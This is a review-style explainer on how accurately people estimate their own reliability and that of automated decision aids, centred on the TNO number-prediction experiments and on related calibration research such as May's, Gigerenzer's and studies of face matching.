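# How accurately people judge their own reliability and that of an automated aid, and whether practice helps

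## What does it mean to judge oneself and an aid accurately?

An automated decision aid proposes an answer and leaves the final decision to a person. Alarm systems in process plants and hospitals are examples, and so is a language model when someone asks it a question and must decide what to do with the reply. Both the aids and the people who use them make mistakes, so users have to estimate how often the aid is right and how often they would be right without it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined these estimates for more than thirty years, and researchers on current AI systems now examine them too.

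Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, gave 80 students in Tel Aviv a simulated quality-control job. Each picture of vertical bars stood for a product. Faulty products had bars of a different average length from intact ones, but the two ranges overlapped, so nobody could be right every time. The student clicked either "sort out" or "pass". One second after the picture appeared, a coloured cue came up beneath it, red if the aid classed the product as faulty and green if it did not. Suppose the bars look fine to the student but the cue is red. Either the student or the aid is wrong, and because half of all the products are faulty, the base rate favours neither answer. To choose between them, the student has to estimate both their own reliability and the aid's.

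When a student and her aid disagree, she should go with whichever is right more often. Wiczorek and Meyer built one aid whose cues were correct 90% of the time and another whose cues were correct 70% of the time, and they chose the bars so that a student without an aid would be correct about 80% of the time. She should therefore defer to the better aid but keep her own answer when she disagrees with the worse one. But she has to rely on her own estimates of how often she and the aid are right, and either estimate may be wrong.

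*Closed-Loop Adaptive Decision Support Based on Automated Trust Assessment* (van Maanen, Klos and van Dongen, 2007) names three conditions under which the problem of judging oneself and an aid arises: the person and the aid can each answer the same problem, it is not obvious which of them does better, and there is some feedback from which to judge them.

### The terms

*True reliability* is the share of cases in which a person or an aid is correct. *Perceived reliability* is the share in which someone believes that they, or the aid, are correct. *Calibration error* is perceived reliability minus true reliability. If an aid is right in 80 cases out of 100 and its user believes it is right in 65, her calibration error about the aid is −15 percentage points. A negative error is called *under-trust* and a positive one *over-trust*. These terms also apply to how people judge themselves, where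 everyday English would use "underconfidence" and "overconfidence". *Relative trust* is the perceived reliability of the aid minus the perceived reliability of oneself. When it is above zero, the person thinks the aid is more reliable than they are.

Perceived reliability is only part of what people usually mean by trust. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that much later work builds on, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. They say this attitude depends on what the automation does, how it works and what its designers built it for. An estimate of the percentage of correct answers covers only what the automation does, but it has the great advantage that it can be compared with a true value. Wiczorek and Meyer also asked their students to rate their trust in the aid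 on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very much", and those ratings have no true value to show how many points too high they are.

*Reliance* is taking the aid's answer as one's own. Lee and See distinguish this behaviour from trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. *Under-reliance* is rejecting the aid's answer when accepting it would have made a correct result more likely.

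According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as separate concepts but measure both in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow an AI's predictions. Such a count is a poor guide to what people believe. A user who agrees with the aid may have reached the same answer alone, so only disagreements show whether she relies on it. Even then the cause is unclear, because a user who overrules the aid may have rated it too low or herself too high. To find out which, the experimenter has to ask for both estimates and compare each with actual performance.

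The wording of the question also matters. Researchers can ask people for *item confidence*, a rating of the chance that a particular answer is right, or for an *overall estimate*, a judgement of the percentage correct over many answers. The two can differ, since someone may feel 80% sure of each answer as she gives it and afterwards guess that she got 65% right. The calibration errors in the rest of this section concern overall estimates.

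### Right on average and right about differences

An estimate can be good in two separate ways. Lee and See use *calibration* for the match between a person's trust and the automation's capability, and *resolution* for how finely that trust distinguishes a more capable system from a less capable one. Resolution is poor when large differences in capability lead to only small differences in trust.

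A person's average error in rating aids is independent of their ability to tell the aids apart, as an invented example shows. Three aids are right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time. Anna rates them at 74%, 75% and 76%, so her average error is zero, but she barely distinguishes the best aid from the worst. Ben rates them at 40%, 55% and 70%, which is 20 points too low for each aid but captures the differences between them perfectly. Both would pick the best of the three, though Anna's margin is so thin that a little noise in her ratings could change her choice. Ben's error may matter a great deal when he decides whether to use an aid at all, since he will compare his low ratings with some estimate of his own ability.

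The same distinction applies to single answers. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw an AI's confidence score and judged whether the AI was correct. The experimenters made the scores too high in one condition, too low in another, and reversed in a third, where high confidence went with low accuracy. The study measures participants' discrimination (telling right answers from wrong ones) separately from their calibration. The reversed scores show why both measures are useful. They mislead anyone who takes them at face value, but someone who has learned that higher confidence means lower accuracy can still use them to judge the AI's answers.

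Trust also varies in what Lee and See call specificity. An operator may trust a whole system or only one function of it, and her trust may follow the system's performance from moment to moment or only over the long run. Even if her overall estimate of the aid's reliability is exactly right, she can therefore still be wrong about it in the conditions she is facing now.

### Where the comparison with oneself comes from

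The idea that people weigh trust in a machine against confidence in themselves goes back to John Lee and Neville Moray, who worked with a simulated pasteurization plant in the early 1990s. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes their 1992 experiment. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, each of which they could leave on automatic or control by hand. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and a pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40.

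Lee's (1992) doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments with a plant of this kind. In the first, trust changed with the faults, but the effect of a fault was spread over several trials. The second added self-confidence. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the three automatic controllers, and the third experiment repeated the result under different faults. These figures are high for behavioural data, but they do not isolate the effect of the comparison between trust and self-confidence, because the model also included operators' individual biases.

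In 2004 Lee and See combined this work with research on trust between people and asked when trust is appropriate. They plotted trust against the automation's capability, with calibrated trust along the diagonal. Over-trust lies above the diagonal and leads people to use automation where they should not. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, lies below the diagonal. Paper mill operators showed it when they rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits. The graph does not include the operator's own capability. Lee and See treat self-confidence separately, as one of several factors that determine whether trust leads to use. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust tend to choose manual control, while operators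 with low self-confidence tend to choose the automatic controller.

In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) define an operator's preference for automatic control as trust minus self-confidence. They compare this preference with the true difference between what the automation can do and what the operator can do by hand. In their model, the operator switches between automatic and manual control only when the preference passes a threshold, so a small advantage for either one does not prompt a switch. The model also assumes that, given enough time and clear information, the operator's beliefs about both capabilities become accurate and the preference settles at the true difference.

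Later authors have kept the idea. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, a study of people matching faces with an algorithm's help, cites it to explain why participants who viewed the algorithm favourably gained more from using it. Wiczorek and Meyer call it the "confidence vs. trust hypothesis", but their own results did not support it, which is one reason to doubt that people really choose this way. The arithmetic of the comparison holds even if they don't.

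### The perceived gap

Call the aid's true reliability minus the person's the *true gap*. The *perceived gap* is the same difference between the two perceived figures, in other words relative trust. Each perceived figure equals the true figure plus the calibration error, so

perceived gap = (true reliability of the aid + error about the aid) − (true reliability of oneself + error about oneself).

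Rearranging the terms gives

**perceived gap = true gap + (error about the aid − error about oneself).**

A person's estimate of the gap between the aid's reliability and her own is off by exactly the difference between her error about the aid and her error about herself. If the two errors are equal, they cancel, and she judges the gap correctly even if she is badly wrong about both.

The following figures are an illustration and come from no experiment. A person is right 70% of the time and her aid 80%.

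| | Person | Aid | Gap in favour of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reliability | 70% | 80% | +10 points |
| She underrates both by 15 points | 55% | 65% | +10 points |
| Practice corrects only her self-estimate | 70% | 65% | −5 points |

At first she underestimates both herself and the aid by 15 points, and she correctly prefers the aid. Practice then teaches her exactly how good she is, but her estimate of the aid doesn't change. She now wrongly prefers herself, even though one of her estimates has become perfect and the other is no worse than before. Experiments at the Dutch research institute TNO found this kind of uneven correction. Practice with feedback corrected people's estimates of themselves but left their estimates of the aid too low.

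The effect of the mistake is easy to calculate for a task with two possible answers. If she sides with the aid whenever they disagree, she gets 80 out of 100 correct, the same as the aid. If she always sides with herself, she gets 70. If her errors and the aid's are independent, they will disagree on about 38 items in 100, and the aid will be right on 24 of those and she on 14. She could do better than either rule if she knew which of her answers were reliable and which were guesses, and overruled the aid only on the reliable ones. That requires good item confidence, which an accurate overall estimate does not provide.

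Better self-knowledge need not do harm. It does in the example because the aid's true lead, 10 points, is smaller than the 15 points by which she still underrates it. Had the aid been right 90% of the time, she would have put it at 75% and herself at 70%, and would still have chosen correctly. The effect also depends on how she rates herself at the start. Someone who overrates herself at 85% instead of 70%, and puts the same 80% aid at 65%, sees a gap of 20 points in her own favour. An accurate view of herself cuts that gap to 5 points, which still wrongly favours her but is much nearer the truth. On Gao and Lee's account, a perceived lead of 5 points might fall short of the threshold, in which case a person already used to following the aid would go on following it.

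An experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993), which Lee and See describe, comes close to a pure case of unequal errors. The automation was based on the participants' own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did, so the true gap was zero, but they had more confidence in themselves. By the formula, their error about the automation must have been lower than their error about themselves. We can't tell from the difference in confidence alone whether they underrated the machine, overrated themselves or did some of both.

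Correcting only one estimate, whether of oneself or of the aid, does not guarantee a better choice, so studies need to measure both. They tend to neglect people's estimates of themselves. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) considers confidence in oneself and confidence in the AI together, and describes the calibration of self-confidence as a relatively unexplored route to appropriate reliance.

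## What did the experiments that found the difference do?

Kees van Dongen and Peter-Paul van Maanen of TNO asked people to estimate both their own reliability and the aid's. They reported their result in a 2006 conference paper on 40 participants, *Under-reliance on the decision aid*. Van Maanen, van Dongen and Lisette de Koning give a fuller account, covering 79 participants, in the fifth chapter of van Maanen's 2010 dissertation, *Adaptive Support for Human-Computer Teams*. Van Dongen and van Maanen then published a journal article on the subject in 2013, *A framework for explaining reliance on decision aids*.

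### One experiment, several publications

The 40 participants in the 2006 study are almost certainly among the 79 in the larger one. Van Maanen names the 2006 paper as one of the sources of his chapter, and 40 of the 79 gave their own answer before they saw the aid's, as everyone did in 2006. The other 39 saw the aid's answer first. In another chapter of the dissertation, van Maanen reuses the 2006 data and describes the participants as Dutch university students aged 18 to 38, with a mean age of 23, who each received €35. The 79 have the same age range, mean age and pay. However, he counts 43 students in that other chapter and does not explain the extra three.

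The statistics in the larger study also suggest a group of 40 people. The tests of calibration have 39 degrees of freedom for one block of trials and 79 for two blocks together. Such tests have one fewer degree of freedom than observations, so there were 40 observations per block and 80 in all, with each of the 40 people counted twice. The 79 degrees of freedom match the number of participants in the whole study only by coincidence. The finding that practice corrects one estimate but not the other therefore comes from these 40 people, not from the 39 who saw the aid's answer first.

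Two of the chapter's three authors also worked on the 2013 article, which has the same subject. Unless the article used new participants, it is another report of the same experiment rather than a replication.

### Predicting the next number

Participants read that a software company wanted to evaluate its pattern-learning software before using it for more complex tasks on naval ships. The story said that the software and people were both right about 70% of the time, depending on training. The experimenters included this figure to counter the *perfect automation schema*, the expectation that a machine will make almost no errors. They chose 70% because earlier research and their own pilot runs suggested that people waver between relying on the aid and relying on themselves at this level of accuracy.

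Participants had to predict the next number in a series of 1s, 2s and 3s. The series repeated the pattern 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 until it was 100 numbers long, and the experimenters then changed a tenth of the numbers at random. Someone who had worked out the whole pattern would have been right about 90% of the time, which was the best anyone could do. Participants did not suspect any randomness, so when a number broke the pattern, they concluded that they had not quite found it yet.

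In the condition most relevant here, each trial used four rows of buttons on the screen. The participant clicked a number in the top row. The aid's answer then lit up in the second row, with no indication of how the aid had reached it. In the third row, the participant chose again. She could keep her first answer, switch to the aid's, or pick the remaining number, though van Maanen and colleagues note that participants rarely did the last. The fourth row showed the correct number, in green if her final choice was right and red if it was wrong. The other condition had three rows, which showed the aid's answer, then the participant's only answer, then the correct number.

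The experimenters fixed the aid's answers beforehand, so it did not learn anything. On average 70% of its answers were right, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between blocks, and its errors were placed at random. The experimenters based the answers on the series after the random changes had been made, so the aid was as likely to be right on an altered number as on any other, even though skill could not have helped a participant with the altered ones.

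The colour feedback applied only to the final choice. To find out how often her first answers and the aid's were right, the participant had to compare the correct number with the rows above it. She also had to keep both tallies in her head, because the program showed no history and she wasn't allowed to take notes.

Everyone did 40 practice trials and then two blocks of 100 trials with a short break between them. After each block, participants estimated what percentage of answers they had got right and what percentage the aid had got right, on a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. They did not rate their confidence in individual answers.

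Participants had already done 140 trials with feedback when they gave their "before practice" estimates, so the experimenters have no record of what participants believed about themselves or the aid at the outset. They compared the same people's estimates after 140 trials and after 240.

### The two estimates

The table covers the 40 participants who answered before seeing the aid's answer. Entries marked "about" are calculated from van Maanen's other figures. The *t* value is the mean error divided by its standard error, so values further from zero are harder to explain by chance.

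| | Oneself | The aid |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived reliability, both blocks | 48.5% | 63% |
| True reliability, both blocks | about 52.5% | about 70% |
| Calibration error, both blocks | −4 points, *t* = −2.53 | −7 points, *t* = −4.41 |
| Calibration error after block 1 | −5 points, *t* = −2.16 | −7 points, *t* = −2.47 |
| Calibration error after block 2 | about −3 points, *t* = −1.46 | −8 points, *t* = −3.79 |

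After the first block, participants on average underrated both themselves and the aid, and both errors were statistically significant. After the second block, the error about themselves was smaller and no longer significant, but the error about the aid was as large as before. Individuals varied a good deal. Some overrated themselves and others underrated themselves, and although most underrated the aid, some overrated it.

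The evidence that under-trust in the aid persisted is much stronger than the evidence that people corrected their self-estimates. After 240 trials, the average error in estimates of the aid was still −8 points (*t* = −3.79), which is hard to dismiss as chance. The correction of the self-estimate was only about 2 points, and the standard error of the average error was slightly more than 2 points in each block. Van Maanen reports no test of whether the self-estimate changed between blocks. The claim also requires that it changed by more than the estimate of the aid did, and he does not test that either. He infers the correction from a significant error in one block and a non-significant error in the next, but errors of −5 and −3 points can easily fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold without differing reliably from each other.

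The results for both blocks together also seem more certain than they are, because the analysis treats 80 estimates as independent. They come in pairs from 40 people, and someone who underrates herself after one block will probably do so after the next. For the pooled error in people's estimates of their own reliability, van Maanen reports *p* < .01, but with a *t* of −2.53 that is true only for a one-sided test.

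He also cites, as evidence of learning, a rise in the correlation between people's perceived and true reliability, from .42 after the first block to .51 after the second. This correlation measures whether the more accurate participants rated themselves higher, which is closer to resolution than to calibration. With 40 people, chance could easily produce a rise of that size.

Participants put the aid 14.5 points ahead of themselves, but its true lead was about 17.5 points. They therefore judged the gap about 3 points too small, which by the previous section's formula is the difference between an error of −7 and one of −4. By the same arithmetic, they judged the gap about 2 points too small after the first block and about 5 points too small after the second. Practice seems to have made the comparison slightly worse, as the uneven correction would predict. But the aid's lead was so large that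 the average participant still ranked the two correctly, without the reversal in the previous section's invented example.

### What participants blamed for the errors

Van Maanen and his co-authors expected people to excuse their own errors more readily than the aid's. They based this on attribution theory, an account of how people explain success and failure. Participants rated how much temporary, external and uncontrollable factors explained their own errors and the aid's, from −3 (not at all) to 3 (absolutely).

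Participants attributed their own errors to temporary factors more than they did the aid's errors, with means of 0.41 and 0.05 (*t*(79) = 2.02, *p* < .05). On the whole, they rejected the idea that errors were beyond control, and they rejected it more firmly for the aid's errors (mean −0.85) than for their own (mean −0.26; *t*(79) = 2.92, *p* < .05). They also rejected external causes for both, with means of −0.79 and −1.09, but the difference was not significant (*t*(77) = 1.66).

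The authors suggest that this difference in blame probably explains why people were less forgiving of the aid, but their data do not show a link between the two. If the explanation is right, the participants who thought the aid's errors were most lasting and most avoidable should also have underrated it most, and van Maanen reports no such correlation. The differences are also small for a seven-point scale.

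Participants may even have been right about temporary causes. A student could still learn more of the pattern, so some of her errors were temporary. The aid could not learn, and the experimenters held it at 70% throughout, so participants who expected it to stay unreliable were right. The ratings of control are different because the aid's errors were random and nothing in the situation could have prevented them, though participants had no way to discover this.

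### What they did when they disagreed

When participants' first answers differed from the aid's, they switched to the aid's answer 52% of the time and kept their own 48% of the time, which was not a significant difference (*t*(79) = −0.78, *p* = .44). Yet the same people rated the aid's reliability well above their own (*t*(79) = −5.79, *p* < .01). Van Maanen describes this as a belief that the aid was "30% more reliable", which is a relative difference: 63 is 30% higher than 48.5, or 14.5 points.

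Van Maanen's benchmark is that people who think the aid is 30% more reliable than themselves should rely on it at least 30% more often than on themselves, or about 57% of the time against 43%. He tests the observed 52% reliance on the aid only against an even split. Judging by the spread that test implies, 52% is not clearly different from 57% either.

If the participants' errors and the aid's were independent, then in every 100 trials the aid alone would be right on about 33 and the participant alone on about 16. A participant who couldn't tell which of her own answers were reliable should therefore have sided with the aid in every disagreement. By this stricter benchmark, a near-even split between the aid's answers and the participants' own is hard to justify and amounts to considerable under-reliance on the aid.

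Miscalibration cannot be the main reason participants underused the aid, at least on average. They knew that the aid was better than they were, and they underestimated its lead by only about 3 points. If they had acted on their own estimates, they would have followed it far more often. Estimation errors may well have mattered for the minority who rated themselves above the aid.

Van Maanen looked for other influences with a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each factor predicts when the others stay constant. Three factors predicted how often people stuck to their own answer in a disagreement, and they had almost equal weight:

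- People kept their own answer more often when they rated themselves higher relative to the aid (β = .32).
- They also kept it more often when they found their own reasoning easier to understand than the aid's (β = .28).
- They kept it less often when they felt more responsible for the outcome (β = −.29).

A β of .32 means that a one-standard-deviation increase in the factor is associated with an increase of about a third of a standard deviation in reliance on oneself. Together, the factors explained 38% of the variance, so most of the variation between people came from other sources.

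The result for understandability is unsurprising, because participants could not see any of the aid's reasoning. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated their own decision process at 0.64 and the aid's at −0.93 (*t*(79) = 7.07, *p* < .01). The result for responsibility may surprise anyone who expects responsible people to insist on their own judgement. The authors suggest that giving up a first answer takes mental effort, and that people who feel responsible are more willing to make it. But participants rated understandability and responsibility after they had made their choices. Someone who had mostly followed her own hunches might have called them understandable for that reason. The experiment did not vary the aid's transparency or the participants' responsibility, so the regression cannot show whether the perceptions influenced the choices or the choices influenced the ratings.

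People who rated themselves highly also tended to rate the aid highly (*r* = .45). The aid was about equally reliable for everyone, so differences in its ratings came mostly from the raters. Some people seem to be generally optimistic or pessimistic in both estimates, and this shared part of the error cancels when the two estimates are compared.

### Advice before or after one's own answer

Final answers matched the aid's about equally often whether the aid answered first (72.2% of trials) or the participant did (72.5%; *t*(155) = −0.19, *p* = .85). The authors had expected people to copy the aid more when it went first, because they could accept its answer without working out their own. Matching is a weak measure of reliance, however, because people can agree with the aid without relying on it. Reliance could be measured only in the group that answered before the aid did.

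Participants who saw the aid's answer first rated their own reliability higher (63.1%) than those who answered first (48.5%; *t*(154) = −5.72, *p* < .01). The authors call this surprising, but the two groups were probably rating different things. Participants in the aid-first group gave only one answer per trial, after seeing the aid's advice, so when they judged their "own performance" they were judging aided answers, which should be right more often than unaided ones.

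The ratings of the aid are easier to compare, since the aid was equally good in both groups. The aid-first group rated its accuracy at 67.2% and the other group at 63.1% (*t*(154) = 1.93, *p* = .055). The aid was designed to be 70% accurate, so the aid-first group's rating was only about 3 points too low. Van Maanen reports no test of calibration for this group. Strong under-trust in the aid may depend on people committing to an answer before the aid gives a different one.

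Van Maanen does find an effect of order among people who trusted themselves more than the aid. Their answers matched the aid's on 68% of trials when they answered first and on 72% when the aid did, a difference that just misses the usual threshold for significance (*t*(65) = 1.95, *p* = .056). He calls the tendency to stick to one's own first answer a "self bias", as a counterpart to the better-known automation bias, in which people follow a machine to save effort. Among people who trusted the aid more, there was no difference (*t*(87) = 0.1, *p* = .9). The degrees of freedom imply that these two groups together contain all 156 pairs of ratings. Ratings were in steps of 10, so many people must have given themselves and the aid the same figure, and one of the groups must include them.

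### Could something else explain the difference?

*Unlike the aid, the participants could improve.* The dissertation contains a sign that practice did help. In the 2006 data, the share of participants' reliance decisions that were correct rose significantly, from 65% in the first block to 67% in the second. The rise may reflect better predictions or better choices between the two answers. Van Maanen reports these figures for comparison with a computer model that van Maanen and Klos later ran on the same data.

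If a person's true reliability rises while her estimate stays the same, she underrates herself by more than before, so under-trust shrinks only if her estimate rises faster than her skill. Improvement could still produce this pattern indirectly. Suppose a student gets 40% right in the first half of a block and 60% in the second, so her true figure is 50%. She remembers the early failures best and gives the first half twice the weight of the second, so she estimates about 47%. In the next block she is right 60% of the time throughout. The same weighting now gives exactly 60%, and her error disappears although she is no better at judging herself. The aid's errors were spread evenly, so this habit would not have changed how people rated it. With only one estimate per block, we can't rule out this kind of explanation. Estimates every 20 trials could have tested it.

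*The stated 70% may have anchored the estimates, but anchoring cannot explain the direction of either error.* Participants were really right about 52.5% of the time, so if they had started from 70% and adjusted too little, they would have overrated themselves. They underrated themselves. They would also have rated the aid correctly, because it really was right 70% of the time, but they put it at 63%. Anchoring may have made both errors smaller. The story could also have lowered the aid's rating, since anyone who noticed that 70% was much too high for herself had reason to doubt the same figure for the software.

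The aid was about 17 points more reliable than the people, although the experimenters meant the two to be equal, so any comparison between person and machine is also a comparison between a lower percentage and a higher one. People who are unsure of a percentage may shade it towards the middle of the scale. If everyone moved a third of the way towards 50%, they would rate an aid that is right 70% of the time at 63%, as participants did, and themselves at just under 52%, an error of less than one point. The under-trust in the aid would then come entirely from its higher accuracy, with no special attitude to machines, and practice would not remove it as long as people stayed unsure. This can't explain all the results, because participants rated themselves lower than it predicts and the aid-first group rated the same aid at 67%. But the experiments had no condition in which the aid was as fallible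 as its users, so they cannot separate the effect of judging a machine from the effect of judging a higher percentage.

*Practice was short.* Participants had the same number of trials in which to observe themselves and the aid, so brevity alone does not explain why one estimate improved and the other did not. But under-trust in the aid was "persistent" only in the sense that it lasted through 100 further trials in one sitting, which does not show whether it would last through a month of daily use. The questionnaire after the first block may also have altered the second, because participants then knew that they would have to estimate percentages and could start counting. No group received its first questionnaire only at the end, so the effect of practice cannot be separated from the effect of being asked.

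The participants were students with no professional experience with automated aids. They worked on an abstract puzzle and faced no consequences beyond the experiment. Van Maanen and his co-authors expect the results to carry over to realistic work because they think the decision about whom to rely on is largely independent of the task, but they did not test this. In the closing chapter of the dissertation, van Maanen is more guarded and writes that it remains to be proven whether his laboratory results scale up to real applications on frigates or in air traffic control towers.

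## Do people usually rate themselves and their aids too low or too high?

The participants in the TNO experiments underrated both themselves and their aid. Psychologists have found in many other experiments that people are overconfident about what they know, but most of those experiments measured confidence in individual answers, while the TNO participants gave overall estimates. The same person can be overconfident by one measure and underconfident by the other.

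### Judging each answer and judging the total

R. S. May was the first to report this reversal, in 1987 and 1988. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues summarize her figures in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (1996). Students answered questions about psychology and got 72% of them right. Their confidence in single answers averaged 81%, which was 9 points too high, but their estimates of the percentage they had got right averaged 63%, which was 9 points too low.

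These two judgments contradict each other. A student who is 81% sure of her answers on average should expect 81% of them to be right. People evidently don't estimate how many answers they got right by averaging their confidence in each one. Later studies found the same pattern, although the amount of underestimation varied considerably.

Brenner and colleagues considered two explanations. People may use a confidence scale differently from a percentage-correct scale, or they may base the two judgments on different evidence. They illustrate the second with an example from Griffin and Tversky. A sportscaster who predicts a single game weighs the strengths of the two teams. When he estimates how many games he will predict correctly, he considers how hard games are to predict and how well he has done before. He may have good arguments for each prediction and still remember that many of his earlier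 ones were wrong.

To separate the explanations, Brenner and colleagues used a task in which both judgments would rest on the same evidence. They had 206 Stanford students describe their personalities on three dimensions and answer 78 two-option questions, such as whether they enjoyed gambling. Another 39 students then saw a short profile, such as "extrovert, intuitive, decisive". Half predicted how one randomly chosen person with that profile had answered each question and stated their confidence in each prediction. The other half predicted which answer most people with the profile had given and estimated the percentage who had given it.

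The two groups had nearly the same results. Confidence averaged 72.1% and accuracy 59.6%, so thinking in percentages of people did not eliminate overconfidence. Brenner and colleagues conclude that May's reversal occurs because people base the two judgments on different evidence. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because nobody in it estimated their own score and the second group still judged one question at a time. It provides evidence against the scale as an explanation, but it does not show what people think about when they estimate a total.

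*Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) proposed that people use different knowledge to judge a single answer than to estimate their total score. Suppose someone has to say which of two German cities is larger and doesn't know. She may notice that only one of them has a football team in the top division. In West Germany in 1988–89, the city with the team was the larger one in 91% of such pairs, so if experience has taught her how good this clue is, she will be about 91% sure. When she estimates how many of 50 questions she got right, she thinks about earlier quizzes instead. Quiz writers like questions that catch people out, so she expects a fair number of mistakes. If this quiz has no trick questions, her estimate will be too low.

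In a test of this idea, 80 students at the University of Konstanz answered 350 questions without feedback. Fifty were general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. The other 300 asked which of two West German cities had more inhabitants, with the pairs formed from a random sample of large cities. After each answer the students rated their confidence, and after every 50 answers they estimated how many they had got right.

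On the general-knowledge questions, the students were right 52.9% of the time, but their confidence in individual answers averaged 66.7%. Their estimates of their total score were closer, only about one answer in 50 too low. On the city questions, they were right 71.7% of the time and their confidence in individual answers averaged 70.8%, but their estimates of their total score were about nine answers in 50 too low. Of the 80 students, 71 underestimated their score on the city questions.

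The students thought they had got about 51% of the general-knowledge questions and 53% of the city questions right, but their true scores on the two sets differed by almost 19 points. This makes their good overall estimates on general knowledge less impressive, because an estimate of about 50% happened to fit that harder set. Every question had two options, so guessing at random would also have scored about 50%. One participant estimated 23 correct answers out of 50, which is worse than chance, in each of three blocks of city questions, but had really got 40, 35 and 32.

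Gigerenzer and colleagues finally asked the same students to estimate what percentage of their answers at each level of confidence were right. For answers they had called 100% certain, the students estimated 93%, and the true figure was 88.8%. Across all levels, their estimates averaged 64.8%, against a true score of 69.1%. So the students rated their accuracy on the same 350 answers at about 70% when they judged each answer, 65% when they judged by level of confidence, and 53% when they judged blocks of 50, which on its own would suggest they were badly underconfident.

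### Hard questions and easy ones

People are usually overconfident on hard questions and less so on easy ones, where they may even be underconfident. Brenner and colleagues call this *difficulty effect* "hardly surprising", because part of it is arithmetic. If confidence changes little between sets of questions while accuracy changes a lot, confidence minus accuracy must rise as accuracy falls.

They illustrate the effect with a summary by Juslin, Olsson and Björkman of some 25 sets of data, all with randomly sampled questions. On average, people in these studies were well calibrated. But they were overconfident, by a mean of 7 points, in all five sets where accuracy was 65% or lower, and underconfident, by a mean of 5 points, in all four sets where it was above 78%.

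The summary was part of a dispute. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, people judge their knowledge well, and overconfidence appears when experimenters pick unusually tricky questions. If so, sampling questions at random should remove it, as it did for the German cities. Brenner and colleagues reply that overconfidence persists on hard questions even when they are sampled at random. In one of their examples, students compared the populations of randomly paired American states and were 75% confident but only 68% correct. The Juslin figures support Brenner and colleagues on this point. Either way, whether participants look overconfident depends largely on which questions a study uses.

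The overall estimates in Konstanz follow the same pattern at a lower level. They stayed near 50%, which was about right for a set on which the students scored 53% and far too low for one on which they scored 72%. The TNO participants' low self-estimates fit this pattern, though their error of about 4 points was much smaller than the error for the cities. It may have been smaller because they saw the correct answer on every trial, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to feedback.

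Overall estimates can also be too high. Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, describes a study in which people tended to overestimate how well they would do at trivia questions, at predicting American football games and Academy Award winners, and at a drawing game like Pictionary. These estimates were forecasts, whereas May's students and those in Konstanz judged answers they had already given. People may be more optimistic about a test they have not yet taken. But a study of face matching shows that forecasts are not always too high.

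### Aids that give only an answer

Studies of simple decision aids mostly find that people trust them too little. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* and report that people often underestimate the reliability of automation that makes some mistakes. In one study they cite, Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang (2001) found that participants underrated automated diagnostic aids, even though such aids can help people diagnose faults better than they would alone.

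People's expectations of an aid affect how reliable they later judge it to be. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers with a simulated warehouse. The experimenters told each participant that the automation was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, although it was 75% reliable for everyone. Those told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those told 90% judged it more accurately.

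The group that heard 75% is the most informative, because these participants were given the correct figure and still underestimated the aid. Using the aid seems to have lowered their estimate, and the group that heard 90% may have been accurate only because the same effect offset a figure that was 15 points too high. The TNO participants also underrated their software after reading an accurate figure for it, so describing an aid accurately does not guarantee that people will judge it accurately.

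In the main experiment of *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the same 160 people estimated both their own accuracy and the aid's. On each trial, participants saw two photographs of unfamiliar faces and decided whether both showed the same person. They judged 40 pairs alone and then 40 with a facial recognition system's answer on the screen. The experimenters had added a few errors to a real system's answers so that 38 of the 40 (95%) were correct. They told participants this figure more than once and excluded anyone who couldn't recall it at the end. Participants received no feedback on their answers, but before the second half they saw three example pairs and learned that the system had got two right and one wrong.

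| | True accuracy | Mean estimate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself, before starting | 82.2% | 71.9% | about −10 points |
| Oneself, after 40 pairs alone | 82.2% | 64.2% | about −18 points |
| The system, before using it | 95% | 88.0% | −7 points |
| Oneself with the system's help, before using it | 91.3% | 81.5% | about −10 points |

Participants underrated themselves before they began, unlike the people in Bittel's account, and forty trials without feedback made them underrate themselves more. They realized they might be wrong whenever a pair was difficult, but they had no way to learn how often they had been right. The experimenters conclude that people overestimated how hard the task was. This was also an easy version of a face-matching task, since people in earlier research averaged 76.4% on the same pairs, and people's estimates of their overall accuracy tend to be lowest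 relative to their actual accuracy when a task is easy.

The estimates also had poor resolution, meaning that they barely distinguished people who were good at matching faces from people who were not. Participants' estimates before they started had no reliable correlation with their actual accuracy (.12). After the 40 pairs, the correlation was reliable but weak (.18).

Participants underestimated the system's reliability by 7 points on average, but they were divided. The median estimate was 95%, so about half of them accepted the stated figure or went slightly above it. The rest pulled the average down, some of them drastically, with the lowest estimate at 19%. The examples may have contributed, because the system was right only two times out of three in them, and some participants may have given that more weight than the stated figure. Participants under-trusted the system before they had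 used it, so this can't be a reaction to errors made while working with it.

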